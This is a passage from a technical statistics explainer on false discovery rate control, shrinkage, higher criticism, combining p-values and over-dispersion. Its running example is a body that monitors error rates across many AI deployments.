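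The formula assumes that every comparison is drawn at random from the same mixture of null and real effects, so it does not account for a recent change of model unless the body analyses the affected deployments separately. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) removes the assumption that chance decides which hypotheses are null. Its version gives the proportion of null comparisons among results of a given size, so the body can use it without a prior probability for each deployment.

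Soloff and colleagues know of no earlier method for estimating the local FDR with a guarantee for a finite number of comparisons. Their procedure limits the probability that the weakest alarm is false to a chosen level ℓ. It subtracts kℓ/m from the kth smallest of the m p-values and raises alarms up to the rank where the result is lowest. If the local FDR rises steadily with the p-value, the weakest alarm is false with probability π₀ × ℓ.

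With the ten p-values and ℓ at 10%, the lowest result is at rank 3 (0.012 − 0.03 = −0.018), so this procedure raises three alarms instead of five. Moving the cutoff from 0.012 to 0.048 would add two alarms, but if all ten comparisons were null, an average of 0.36 p-values would fall between those cutoffs. That is 18% of the two added alarms, which is more than ℓ.

Soloff and colleagues show that if a false alarm does ω times as much harm as a true alarm does good, the best rule is to raise an alarm whenever the local FDR is at most 1/(1 + ω). If the benefit of finding a real shift is nine times the burden of ruling out a false alarm, ω is 1/9 and the limit is 90%. In the running example, this means a threshold of about 3.2 sigma, which gives about 79 real shifts and 74 false alarms. A body with these priorities should accept a list on which nearly half the alarms are false, and an FDR of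 10% would be much too strict.

### How certain alarms affect the others

Because every alarm raises the Benjamini-Hochberg p-value limit, obvious effects make it easier for doubtful ones to pass. Suppose ten of the 1,000 deployments switch to a new model, and all 100 measures on each of them change enough to be certain of raising alarms. These 1,000 alarms lower the threshold for everything else from 3.83 sigma to about 3.0. The other 990 deployments would then produce about 83 true alarms and 119 false ones, so 59% of their alarms would be false. The FDR for the whole list would still be 10%, because the list also includes the 1,000 certain alarms, which are all true.

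The mortality result in the heart attack trial depends on the same effect. Without the three strongest outcomes, the family would have had 12 comparisons. Mortality would have had the smallest p-value, and its limit would have been 0.05/12, or 0.0042. None of the 12 would have passed. The evidence that the new treatment saves lives therefore counts as a discovery only because the trial also measured bleeding and allergic reactions.

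The body can avoid the problem by putting deployments with announced model changes in a separate family before it sees the data. It also shouldn't apply the FDR of the whole list to only part of the list. If a journalist picks out only the alarms about user complaints, more than 10% of those may be false on average.

Software often reports an adjusted p-value for each comparison, which is the smallest α at which that comparison would raise an alarm. Goeman (2026) warns in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* that people often misread these values as properties of single hypotheses, when they depend on the whole set of discoveries. In the table of ten, the adjusted p-value at rank 4 is 0.096, which comes entirely from the p-value at rank 5 (0.048 × 10/5).

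### Storey's estimate of the null share

The formula α × m₀/m also means that Benjamini-Hochberg is stricter than it needs to be when many effects are real. If half of the comparisons had shifted, a body willing to accept an FDR of 10% would get 5%. John Storey proposed estimating the null share, m₀/m, and dividing α by it.

Null p-values fall evenly between 0 and 1, while real effects rarely produce large ones. Nearly all the p-values above 0.5, for example, should therefore come from null comparisons, and there should be about as many null p-values below 0.5. Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas (2026), in *Tiny but uniform improvements of adaptive BH procedures via compound e-values*, give the estimate in a form equivalent to

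estimated null share = (1 + number of p-values above τ) / (m × (1 − τ))

where τ is a cutoff such as 0.5. Two of the ten p-values are above 0.5, so the estimate is 3/5, or 0.6. Benjamini-Hochberg then runs at 10%/0.6, or 16.7%, and raises seven alarms instead of five. An estimate based on two p-values is crude, but the extra 1 in the numerator makes up for this, and the FDR still stays below 10% if the comparisons are independent.

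In the running example, the true null share is 99.9%, and the estimate would usually be within half a percentage point of it, so the method would barely change α. Sometimes the estimate would exceed 1, making the rule slightly stricter than ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg. Goeman notes that methods of this kind gain power when real effects are common and lose power when they are rare, and that nobody has proved them valid under the positive dependence under which Benjamini-Hochberg is valid. These methods also depend on null p-values being evenly spread, and a wrong baseline would make them uneven.

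### Shrinking the estimates

All the methods so far leave each measured deviation as it is and decide whether it is large enough to count as an anomaly. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, change the estimates instead. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false alarms than about claims that get the direction or size of an effect wrong.

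Their method, a hierarchical or multilevel model, treats the true effects in different groups as draws from one distribution, usually a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. For a group with raw result y and standard error e, the new estimate is

estimate = (μ/s² + y/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This weighted average pulls each result towards the common mean, more strongly when the group's own data are noisy or the groups differ little from one another. The analyst estimates μ and s from all the groups together, so the data determine how much to shrink. For a comparison between two groups with equal standard errors, shrinkage multiplies the number of sigma by 1/√(1 + e²/s²), which is always less than one.

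Gelman and colleagues used data from eight schools that coached pupils for the SAT, an American university admissions test. The largest raw effect was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the model shrank it to 11. They then simulated 1,000 studies in which the true effects varied between schools with a standard deviation of 5 points, and compared every pair of schools. Without shrinkage, 7% of the comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With shrinkage, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. The share of studies with at least one significant comparison fell from 47% to 5%, although the model did not explicitly correct for the number of comparisons.

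The amount of shrinkage depends heavily on the shape of the assumed distribution. In the running example, nearly all of the 100,000 true shifts are zero, so their standard deviation is only about 0.13 standard errors. A normal model with that spread would shrink a deviation of 4 standard errors to 0.06 and hide every real shift, because a normal curve cannot describe a population in which nearly all shifts are zero and a few are large. A model with separate groups for null and shifted comparisons can describe this population, but deciding which group a comparison belongs to is the same problem as estimating its local FDR.

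Gelman and colleagues accept that FDR methods may make particular sense in fields like genetics, where researchers expect some real effects among a vast number of zeros. Their objection is stronger for quantities that always differ a little, such as average test scores in different American states. The monitoring body also has measures of this kind. If a measure's true value typically drifted by one standard error a month in every deployment, shrinkage would reduce a deviation of 4 standard errors to 2, a better estimate of the true change.

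### Improvements since 2025

Recent methods can raise more alarms than Benjamini-Hochberg with the same limit on the FDR. They use e-values, nonnegative statistics that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against it. In *Bringing closure to FDR control*, Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025) use e-values to describe every FDR method that cannot be improved without some loss.

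Their principle requires checking a list of alarms against each possible set of null comparisons. The e-value against a set must be at least the share of alarms that would be false if that set were the true one, divided by α. A list that passes every check keeps the FDR below α. Xu and colleagues used the principle to improve a stricter relative of Benjamini-Hochberg that allows any dependence between the comparisons, but left open whether it could substantially improve Benjamini-Hochberg itself.

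Goeman answered that in June 2026 with a procedure called closed BH. It never raises fewer alarms than Benjamini-Hochberg and is valid under the same kind of positive dependence. When some p-values are far smaller than they need to be, closed BH makes it easier for larger p-values to pass. In one dataset with 4,919 hypotheses, it raised 1,856 alarms at an FDR of 10%, compared with 1,728 for Benjamini-Hochberg. A researcher who chooses closed BH cannot go back to the shorter Benjamini-Hochberg list after seeing both.

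Ignatiadis and colleagues found improvements to Storey's method and most of its successors, which they describe as tiny.

Closed BH helps most when real effects are common. Goeman proves that when the number of alarms is below the square root of the number of comparisons, closed BH gives the same result as an older method that only replaces the limit kα/m with kα/(m − 1). The monitoring body has about 63 alarms from 100,000 comparisons, which is below the square root, which is 316. Closed BH would raise its limits by a factor of 1.00001, so in almost every month it would produce the same list as the 1995 procedure.

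## What correction costs in missed signals, and when pooling recovers them

In the running example, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% missed 43 of the 100 real shifts when each was 4 standard errors. How many it misses depends much more on the size of the shifts than on the number of comparisons.

### How much more data a larger search needs

A normal curve falls off so quickly that a slightly higher threshold can make up for many more comparisons. The chance that a null comparison exceeds z sigma shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). To keep false alarms rare among m comparisons, the threshold therefore has to be about

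z ≈ √(2 ln m)

This gives 3.0 sigma for 100 comparisons and 4.8 for 100,000.

Witte, Elston and Cardon (2000), in *On the relative sample size required for multiple comparisons*, work out what this means for the amount of data. If a test is to catch a real shift 80% of the time, the shift has to exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors on average. The number of observations needed for each comparison is then

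n = (z + 0.84)² / d²

where z is the Bonferroni threshold and d is the size of the shift relative to the scatter of a single observation. The table uses a 5% family-wise error rate.

| Comparisons | Threshold in sigma | Data per comparison, relative to a single test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 4.89 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 6.2 |

Witte and colleagues report 5.6 for 100,000 comparisons, but their formula gives 5.3. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million takes only 16% more data per comparison.

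If the customer-service company made only one comparison, it would have to grade about 14,000 answers a month to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.3%. The monitoring body would have to grade about 73,000 for the same chance, because it must correct for making 100,000 comparisons.

The calculation assumes that the shift is the same size in every comparison. Witte and colleagues warn that differences in effect size may matter more than the number of comparisons. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) notes that with large samples, an effect big enough to be important will often still pass the Bonferroni threshold, but that the loss of power can be severe in small trials or with many outcomes.

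Bonferroni also makes sample-size planning easy, because the analyst only replaces α with α/m in the usual formula. Nobody knows the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold in advance. According to *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which discusses experiments at technology companies such as Spotify, people rarely calculate sample sizes for that procedure. They plan for the main outcome and apply the correction afterwards.

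### Weak shifts when the data are fixed

A small deployment may not produce 73,000 answers in a month. In the next table, the body's data stay fixed and the size of the 100 real shifts varies. The error rates are for the customer-service deployment, which has 10,000 graded answers and a baseline of 2%.

| Shift in standard errors | Error rate | Found by Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | Found by the 3-sigma rule |
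|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28% | 0.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.42% | 11 | 50 |
| 4 | 2.56% | 57 | 84 |
| 5 | 2.70% | 90 | 98 |

With shifts of 2 standard errors, Benjamini-Hochberg finds one real shift every two or three months and raises no alarms in about two months out of three. Its threshold stays close to Bonferroni's because it raises so few alarms. The 3-sigma rule finds 16 real shifts a month, but it also raises its usual 135 false alarms, so 89% of its alarms are false.

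Any alarm from such a weak shift will overestimate its size, because a lone alarm has to reach about 4.75 sigma to pass, more than twice the true size of the shift.

*Data volume and power of multiple tests with small sample size* (2008) proves a general version of this result. If effects get smaller and the data per test do not grow fast enough, the power of any procedure that limits the share of false discoveries falls to zero. To compensate, the data must grow in proportion to 1/(effect size)², so halving the effect requires four times the data. The body could get that by combining four months, which would turn shifts of 2 standard errors into shifts of 4 if they lasted all four months.

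### Detecting shifts without locating them

If the 100 real shifts are 3 standard errors each, about 185 comparisons will exceed 3 sigma on average, while chance alone would produce 135. The number produced by chance has a standard deviation of 11.6, so the excess is 4.3 sigma. The body can be confident that something has shifted and can estimate that about 50 of the 185 are real, but it can't tell which ones.

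The statistician John Tukey suggested this kind of test in 1976 and called it higher criticism. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell his story of a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey's score for a set of m tests is

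HC = √m × (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

The psychologist's score is −0.43. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would make the tests significant as a whole.

Tukey used α = 5%. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at every α up to a limit, usually 50%, and take the largest. This is also a search, so the threshold for significance has to be higher than 2. In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), they simulated the score for null tests. It exceeded 3.3 in 5% of cases with 125,000 tests, and 3.2 in 5% of cases with 1,000 tests. Both figures are for a version that excludes cutoffs below 1/m, where a single tiny p-value can dominate the score.

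The best cutoff is higher than the size of the shifts. With 100 shifts of 2 standard errors, the expected score is 1.0 at a cutoff of 2 sigma, where half of the shifted comparisons pass, and 1.4 at 3.5 sigma, where only 7% do. The score rises because the higher cutoff removes an even larger share of the null comparisons.

A score of 1.4 is well below 3.3, so higher criticism would miss these shifts in most months. It would work better in a larger search with the same share of shifts. Ten times as many comparisons would multiply the expected score by √10, raising it from 1.4 to 4.4. Donoho and Jin simulated a million comparisons, 1,000 of them shifted by 2 standard errors. Over 100 repetitions, the scores were well separated from those of simulations without any shifts.

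One motivating example in the 2004 paper is detecting a biological attack early, when a few places have slightly raised rates of a symptom but none has an obvious outbreak. Daniel Neill and Jeff Lingwall later applied higher criticism to disease surveillance. They calculate a region's p-value by counting the past periods that had more cases than the current one, adding one, and dividing by the number of past periods plus one. With ten years of monthly data, the smallest possible p-value is 1/121. That is too large for any single region to pass a correction for thousands of regions, but an unusual number of regions at record levels in the same month would still raise the higher criticism score.

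### The detection boundary

The mathematician Yuri Ingster proved that there is a limit below which no test can detect the shifts, however clever it is. To state it, write the share of shifted comparisons and the size of each shift as

share = m^(−β), size = √(2r ln m)

A larger β means rarer shifts, and a larger r means stronger ones. At r = 1, a shift is about as large as the largest deviation that chance produces among m comparisons. The theory describes what happens as m grows while β and r stay fixed. If β is between 1/2 and 1, the shifts are detectable when r is above

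β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4

(1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4

A rough calculation by Donoho and Jin shows where this comes from. Put a cutoff at √(2q ln m). About m^(1−q) null comparisons exceed it, and this number varies by about m^((1−q)/2). The number of shifted comparisons above the cutoff is about m^(1−β−(√q−√r)²). These outgrow the chance variation if

(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)² > 0

The left side is largest when √q = 2√r, which puts the cutoff at twice the size of the shift. The condition then becomes r > β − 1/2. If r is above 1/4, that cutoff would be beyond almost every null comparison, so the best choice is q = 1, which gives the second formula.

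Locating the shifts takes a much stronger signal than detecting that some exist. With a cutoff at the size of the shift, half of the m^(1−β) shifted comparisons pass, along with about m^(1−r) null ones. If r is smaller than β, the null ones far outnumber the shifted ones. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives r = β as the boundary for locating most of the shifts, and r = (1 + √(1 − β))² as the boundary for locating all of them without any false alarms.

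In the running example, one comparison in 1,000 has shifted, and 1/1,000 is 100,000^(−0.6), so β is 0.6.

| Aim | r must exceed | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that something has shifted, with the best test | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Detect it with Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.135 | 1.8 |
| Locate most of the shifts | 0.60 | 3.7 |
| Locate all of them | 2.66 | 7.8 |

Over a wide range of shift sizes, including 3 standard errors, the body can tell that shifts exist but can't locate most of them. Shifts of 1 standard error are undetectable, at least if they are scattered at random among the comparisons.

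These boundaries are only a rough guide for 100,000 comparisons. Higher criticism would usually miss shifts of 2 standard errors, even though they are on the detectable side. Detection can improve extremely slowly as m grows. Donoho and Jin calculate one case above the boundary (β = 0.5 and r = 0.05) in which the expected score is 1.6 with a million comparisons and only 2.3 with ten billion. They are more reassuring in their 2014 review, where they report that numerical studies show a fairly narrow zone between success and failure in reasonably large searches.

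Higher criticism reaches the best possible boundary without knowing β or r. Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg reach it only when β is at least 3/4. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) found the same pattern for regression coefficients. They also showed that analysis of variance, which adds up squared deviations, is essentially optimal when β is at most 1/2. For 100,000 comparisons, β = 1/2 means about 316 real shifts and β = 3/4 means about 18. Tests that sum squares therefore suit searches with more than a few hundred shifts, and tests based on the largest deviations suit searches with fewer than about 18. Higher criticism has the advantage between those numbers, a range that includes the body's 100.

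### Adding up small shifts

If a shift affects many deployments in the same direction, the body can add up the evidence from all of them. Suppose a change in how people phrase their questions raises the error rate of all 1,000 deployments by 0.2 standard errors. In the customer-service deployment, that would be 2.8 more errors in 10,000 answers. The 3-sigma rule would raise about 2.6 alarms on this measure instead of the usual 1.35, a difference nobody would notice.

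The 1,000 deviations, each in standard errors, add up to 200 on average. If the noise is independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √1,000, or 31.6, so the shift is 6.3 sigma. Noise that the deployments share would add up like a real shift. If each deployment answers a million questions a month, this rise, too small to detect in any one deployment, produces 280,000 extra wrong answers a month across all 1,000.

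Dividing this sum by its standard deviation gives the test statistic for Stouffer's method. Fisher's method instead adds up −2 ln p, which gives very small p-values more weight. Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value and is equivalent to checking whether Bonferroni would raise any alarm. The table compares these tests and higher criticism on 1,000 deployments with two patterns of shifts.

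| Test | All 1,000 shifted by 0.2 standard errors | 5 of 1,000 shifted by 4 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 6.3 sigma | 0.6 sigma |
| Fisher | 5.7 sigma | 1.5 sigma |
| Higher criticism (3.2 is significant at 5%) | score of about 5 | score of about 4 |
| Smallest p-value, at the 5% level | 11% chance of an alarm | 98% chance of an alarm |

Stouffer's method is best for the small common shift and nearly useless for the five large ones. The smallest p-value does best on the large shifts but poorly on the common one. Higher criticism is second best on the large shifts and does reasonably well in both cases.

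Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, explain that no method is best in every case because each is the most powerful test against a particular alternative. Stouffer's method is the most powerful when normally distributed results all shift by the same amount. Fisher's is the most powerful when waiting times between events get longer, and Karl Pearson's, which adds up −ln(1 − p), is the most powerful when they get shorter. Pearson's method is therefore worth considering for a body that records the time between serious incidents and wants to detect whether they are becoming more frequent. In 100,000 simulations of another kind of positive-valued data, Fisher's method did best and Pearson's much worse when values were larger than expected, and the order reversed when values were smaller than expected.

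Stouffer's method also allows weights. If the error rate rises by the same number of percentage points in every deployment, the body should weight each deployment's deviation by the square root of its number of graded answers, so that larger deployments count for more.

Stouffer's method depends on the shifts having the same direction. If half of the deployments improved by 0.2 standard errors and half worsened by the same amount, the deviations would cancel and the method would detect nothing. Squared deviations don't cancel, but their sum would exceed its expected value by only 0.9 sigma.

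Which deployments are added together also matters. Suppose 50 deployments use the same underlying model, and an update shifts one measure by 1 standard error in each of them. The sum over all 1,000 deployments would be 1.6 sigma, but the sum over those 50 would be 7.1 sigma. If the body tracked 20 models and 100 measures, it would have 2,000 such sums, and the Bonferroni threshold for them would be 4.1 sigma. The sum over the 50 deployments would easily exceed that threshold, even though Benjamini-Hochberg would almost never detect any of the 50 shifts individually.

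The body has to choose its groups and its test before seeing the data, or correct for having tried several. Fisher's method can have poor power when only some of the p-values contain a signal, so *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) proposes a test that combines two complementary methods.

A significant sum shows that at least one deployment is not null, but an investigator can't tell from it which one to visit. This may not matter when the cause affects every deployment, as a model update would, because the remedy is the same everywhere.

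### Setting the threshold from costs

Pooling does not help with isolated shifts, so the body still has to choose a threshold for individual alarms. An FDR of 5% or 10% is a convention and does not reflect how serious it is to miss a shift, unlike the limit that Soloff and colleagues set on the local FDR.

Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Asymptotic Bayes Optimality Under Sparsity of the Gavrilov-Benjamini-Sarkar Step-Down Testing Procedure*, give an equivalent rule in terms of the likelihood ratio between a shift and no shift. To minimise the total cost of false alarms and misses, the body should raise an alarm when

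likelihood ratio > K, where K = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (null share / shifted share)

If every real shift has the same size s in standard errors, this means a threshold of

s/2 + (ln K)/s

In the running example, the null share divided by the shifted share is 999. The table shows the threshold for three values of the loss from a miss.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Shift | Threshold in sigma | Real shifts found | False alarms |
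|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.7 | 61 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.0 | 85 | 145 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.6 | 92 | 500 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.0 | 17 | 156 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.2 | 44 | 1,570 |

With a false alarm costing half a working day, a 3-sigma rule makes sense if a missed shift costs about ten working days.

The body can also weigh errors differently for different comparisons. It might treat a miss in a deployment that gives medical advice as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a miss in one that recommends films as no worse than a false alarm. For shifts of 4 standard errors, the threshold would be 2.6 sigma for the medical deployment and 3.7 sigma for the film one.

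Nobody knows exactly how much a false alarm should count relative to a miss, or what share of outcomes have really shifted, but rough figures are good enough when shifts are large. If either figure is off by a factor of two, the threshold moves by only 0.17 sigma for shifts of 4 standard errors, but by twice that for shifts of 2 standard errors. *Asymptotic Bayes-optimality under sparsity of some multiple testing procedures* (2010) notes that in large searches, changing the threshold affects the number of misses much less than the number of false alarms. In the table, lowering the threshold from 3.7 to 3.0 sigma multiplies the false alarms by about 15 but finds only 24 more shifts.

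Some procedures need no estimate of the share of real shifts. As the search grows, the total loss from misses and false alarms under Benjamini-Hochberg approaches the minimum if α suits the loss assigned to each error and the shifts are strong enough. Ghosh and Chakrabarti prove the same for a related procedure. But even the best rule cannot find shifts that are too weak. *Model Selection and Multiple Testing* (2015) explains that the minimum detectable size depends on the ratio of the two losses and on how rare the shifts are. When a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the best rule finds fewer than one in 100 shifts of 2 standard errors, because trying to find the rest would add more loss from false alarms than it would save from misses.

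Many organisations decide how many alarms to raise by how many they can investigate. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) analyses selecting a fixed share of candidates, with or without a limit on the FDR. Suppose the monitoring body has three investigators, who can handle about 130 alarms a month. If it gives them the 130 largest deviations, about 77 will be real when shifts are 4 standard errors, and about 15 when they are 2. If nothing has shifted, they will still get 130 alarms, all false, unless the body also limits the FDR.

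A fixed capacity for investigating alarms implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody has stated it. For shifts of 4 standard errors, the 130th alarm is at about 3.27 sigma. That is the best threshold only if a miss is as bad as about six false alarms, or three working days of investigation. If a miss is as bad as losing ten working days, the body should hire more investigators. Lowering the threshold to 3.0 sigma would add about 91 false alarms, which take 45 days to rule out, but it would also find eight more real shifts, which are worth 80 days.

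For shifts of 2 standard errors, more data would help much more than more investigators. If each miss counts as ten lost working days, the body still loses about 910 working days a month at the best threshold. Four times as many graded answers would turn these shifts into shifts of 4 standard errors and reduce the loss to about 225 days. That would save 685 days but require grading another 30,000 answers from each of the 1,000 deployments, or about 44,000 answers for every day saved. No human could grade that many answers in a day, so the extra data would be worth collecting only if the grading were automatic.

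## When the assumed noise is wrong: correlated outcomes and biased baselines

All the corrections so far assume that their input p-values are valid. A p-value depends on an assumption about how much a comparison varies by chance, and monitoring data can violate that assumption in two ways. Comparisons may rise and fall together, so that 1,000 of them provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones would. A measure may also vary more than the formula assumes, or around a different baseline, even when nothing of interest has changed.

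### Noise that deployments share

A rise of 0.2 standard errors in all 1,000 deployments added up to 6.3 sigma when the noise was independent. Suppose instead that the same team of reviewers grades every deployment and is slightly stricter in some months, which gives any two deployments' deviations a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the sum of n deviations with correlation ρ is

n + n(n − 1)ρ

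For 1,000 deployments, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 49,950. The standard deviation of the sum rises from 31.6 to 226, so the same total shift of 200 is now 0.9 sigma.

| Correlation between deployments | Standard deviation of the sum | Significance of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 6.3 sigma |
| 0.001 | 45 | 4.5 sigma |
| 0.01 | 105 | 1.9 sigma |
| 0.05 | 226 | 0.9 sigma |

Adding deployments beyond a thousand would barely change the significance, which approaches 0.2/√0.05 ≈ 0.9 as n grows.

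An analyst who overlooked the correlation would also get false alarms. They would treat any sum above 95 as a 3-sigma result. But because the true standard deviation is 226, the sum would exceed 95 in about a third of the months in which nothing had shifted, and would pass the supposed 5-sigma threshold in about a quarter of them.

The body can cancel shared noise if some deployments are unaffected by the shift. In the example where a model update shifted one measure by 1 standard error in 50 deployments, a correlation of 0.05 between deployments reduces the significance of their sum from 7.1 to 3.8 sigma. If the correlation comes from strict reviewers who affect every deployment equally, subtracting the average of the other 950 deployments from that of these 50 restores the 7.1 sigma. This doesn't work when the shift affects all 1,000 deployments, because there is no unaffected group to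 subtract.

### Positive dependence

The proof that Benjamini-Hochberg limits the FDR assumed independent comparisons. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the limit also holds under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS means that a larger deviation in any null comparison never makes large deviations elsewhere less likely.

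For one-sided tests of normally distributed deviations, it is enough that no null comparison is negatively correlated with any other comparison. Comparisons with real shifts can be correlated with each other in any way. The condition also holds when a single hidden factor pushes every measure in the same direction, as strict reviewers might.

Positive dependence is fairly harmless to the FDR because false alarms then tend to occur together. A null comparison with a very small p-value usually occurs in a month with many other small p-values, so the list of flagged comparisons is long and each false alarm is a smaller share of it.

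The monitoring body could not be sure of meeting the PRDS condition. A deployment that refuses more requests may give fewer wrong answers, which would make the two measures negatively correlated. The body may also want to detect changes in both directions, and Benjamini and Yekutieli left open how widely their result extends to two-sided tests. They mention simulations in which the procedure still worked for some comparisons that violate PRDS.

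### Quiet months and very bad ones

The FDR is an average over many months, and correlation can leave that average unchanged while making the share of false discoveries much higher in some months. The table shows approximate results for Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% in the running example, with 100 real shifts of 4 standard errors. All 100,000 comparisons share one fluctuation, sized to give them a correlation of either 0.05 or 0.5.

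| Shared fluctuation this month | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 33 alarms, fewer than 1 false | usually no alarms |
| Average | 61 alarms, 4 false | 59 alarms, none false |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 130 alarms, 50 false | 9,100 alarms, 9,000 false |

A fluctuation at least as high as in the bottom row occurs about one month in 44. At a correlation of 0.5, the body could therefore go three or four years with short and mostly accurate lists, then get 9,000 false alarms at once. The procedure makes the bad month worse, because each false alarm raises the p-value limit, which allows more false alarms. Yet the long-run FDR is only about 4%, since most months have hardly any false alarms. Someone who checked the procedure against two years of past data would probably conclude that it was too cautious.

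### The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure

For any other pattern of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli run the same procedure but divide α by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

This sum comes from the worst case for one null comparison. Its p-value falls between (j − 1)α/m and jα/m with probability α/m. If a p-value in that range raises an alarm, the list must contain at least j alarms, so the comparison adds at most 1/j to the false share. Summing these contributions over all j gives an expected contribution of at most α/m times the sum. The worst case requires the list to be as short as possible whenever this comparison is on it, whereas positive dependence tends to make the list longer.

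For 100,000 comparisons the sum is about 12, so the procedure runs at a level of 0.83% instead of 10%. In the running example with independent noise, it would find 28 of the 100 real shifts, compared with 57 for ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg and 23 for Bonferroni at 10%.

In a small study, correcting for any possible dependence can remove every discovery. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalyse a 1979 study that compared children with higher and lower lead levels in their shed teeth on 35 measures of behaviour, intelligence and language. Controlling the family-wise error rate at 5% across all 35 measures leaves two significant differences, while Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% gives nine. The version of Benjamini-Hochberg that is valid under any dependence gives none when applied to the same published p-values.

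Benjamini and Yekutieli themselves call the adjustment "very often unneeded". They consider the known arrangement that reaches a similar bound for the family-wise error rate bizarre and rare in practice. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that methods built for the worst case usually lose a good deal of power.

Later results cover some of the intermediate cases. *The FDR-Linking Theorem* (2018) shows that ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the FDR at a meaningful level, though not necessarily at α, if the null comparisons are positively dependent on one another, however they relate to the real effects. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) gives a first bound for negative dependence without the logarithmic correction, and describes it as a step towards tighter ones.

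Ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg is probably the better choice for the monitoring body, provided that staff also look at the month's deviations as a whole before sending out investigators. If 9,000 comparisons raise alarms in one month, a common cause is far more likely than 9,000 separate problems.

### Noise that is wider than the formula

The p-values for the customer-service deployment assume that its error rate is exactly 2% in every normal month, but customers ask harder questions in some months than in others. If the true rate varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points, the monthly deviations spread about 1.2 times as widely as the formula predicts, which statisticians call over-dispersion. The table shows what happens if all 100,000 comparisons are over-dispersed in this way.

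| Rule | Average false alarms with correct noise | With noise 1.2 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 135 | 620 |
| 5 sigma | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 6 | 190 |

The share of false discoveries in the Benjamini-Hochberg list rises from 10% to 74%. The 5-sigma rule still gives few false alarms, but about 50 times as many as it should, while the 3-sigma rule gives about five times as many as it should. The false alarm rate depends more on the exact width of the curve when the threshold is further out.

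More data makes the problem worse. With a million graded answers, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.014 percentage points, but the true rate still varies by 0.09 points. The deviations are then nearly seven times as wide as the formula predicts, so a 3-sigma rule would raise a false alarm in about a third of all months.

### Efron's empirical null

A body with 100,000 comparisons can measure the noise instead of assuming it. Bradley Efron's *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004) proposes fitting a normal curve to the central part of the histogram of all the deviations and using that curve in place of the theoretical one. If the theory is right, half of the null deviations lie within 0.67 standard errors of zero. If half lie within 0.81, the noise is 1.2 times as wide as expected, and the body should divide every deviation by 1.2.

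This brings the share of discoveries that are false back to about 10%, but a real shift of 4 standard errors now counts as only 3.3, and Benjamini-Hochberg finds about 24 of the 100 real shifts instead of 57. Correct p-values cannot recover the 33 lost detections, because the extra noise hides those shifts.

The empirical null can also handle shared noise. In the worst month in the earlier table, the deviations are centred near 1.4 instead of zero and bunched more tightly than usual. Measuring each one from that centre removes nearly all of the 9,000 false alarms. It would also remove a real shift that affected every comparison equally, because the method cannot distinguish a change in all the deployments from a change in the noise.

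The method assumes that most comparisons, typically more than 90%, are null. It also assumes that one curve fits them all, which is a poor assumption if some deployments have 10,000 graded answers and others have a million.

### Spiegelhalter's hospitals

Hospital regulators have the same difficulty with units of very different sizes. *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators* (Spiegelhalter, 2005) uses published data on survival after heart bypass surgery, emergency readmissions and teenage pregnancies. When a rate varies between hospitals or districts much more than chance allows, an implausible number of them fall outside ordinary limits and are labelled abnormal. The differences may come from the patients, local customs or how staff record cases, and a regulator can't realistically investigate half the hospitals in a country.

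Spiegelhalter first recommends trying to explain the extra variation, for example with better adjustment for how ill the patients were. Whatever remains goes into the limits. One approach multiplies every standard error by the same factor, which he estimates from the average squared deviation after pulling in the most extreme hospitals so that they don't inflate it. The other adds the same extra variance to every hospital:

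z = (rate − target) / √(s² + τ²)

Here s is the hospital's own standard error and τ is the usual spread between hospitals that have nothing unusual about them.

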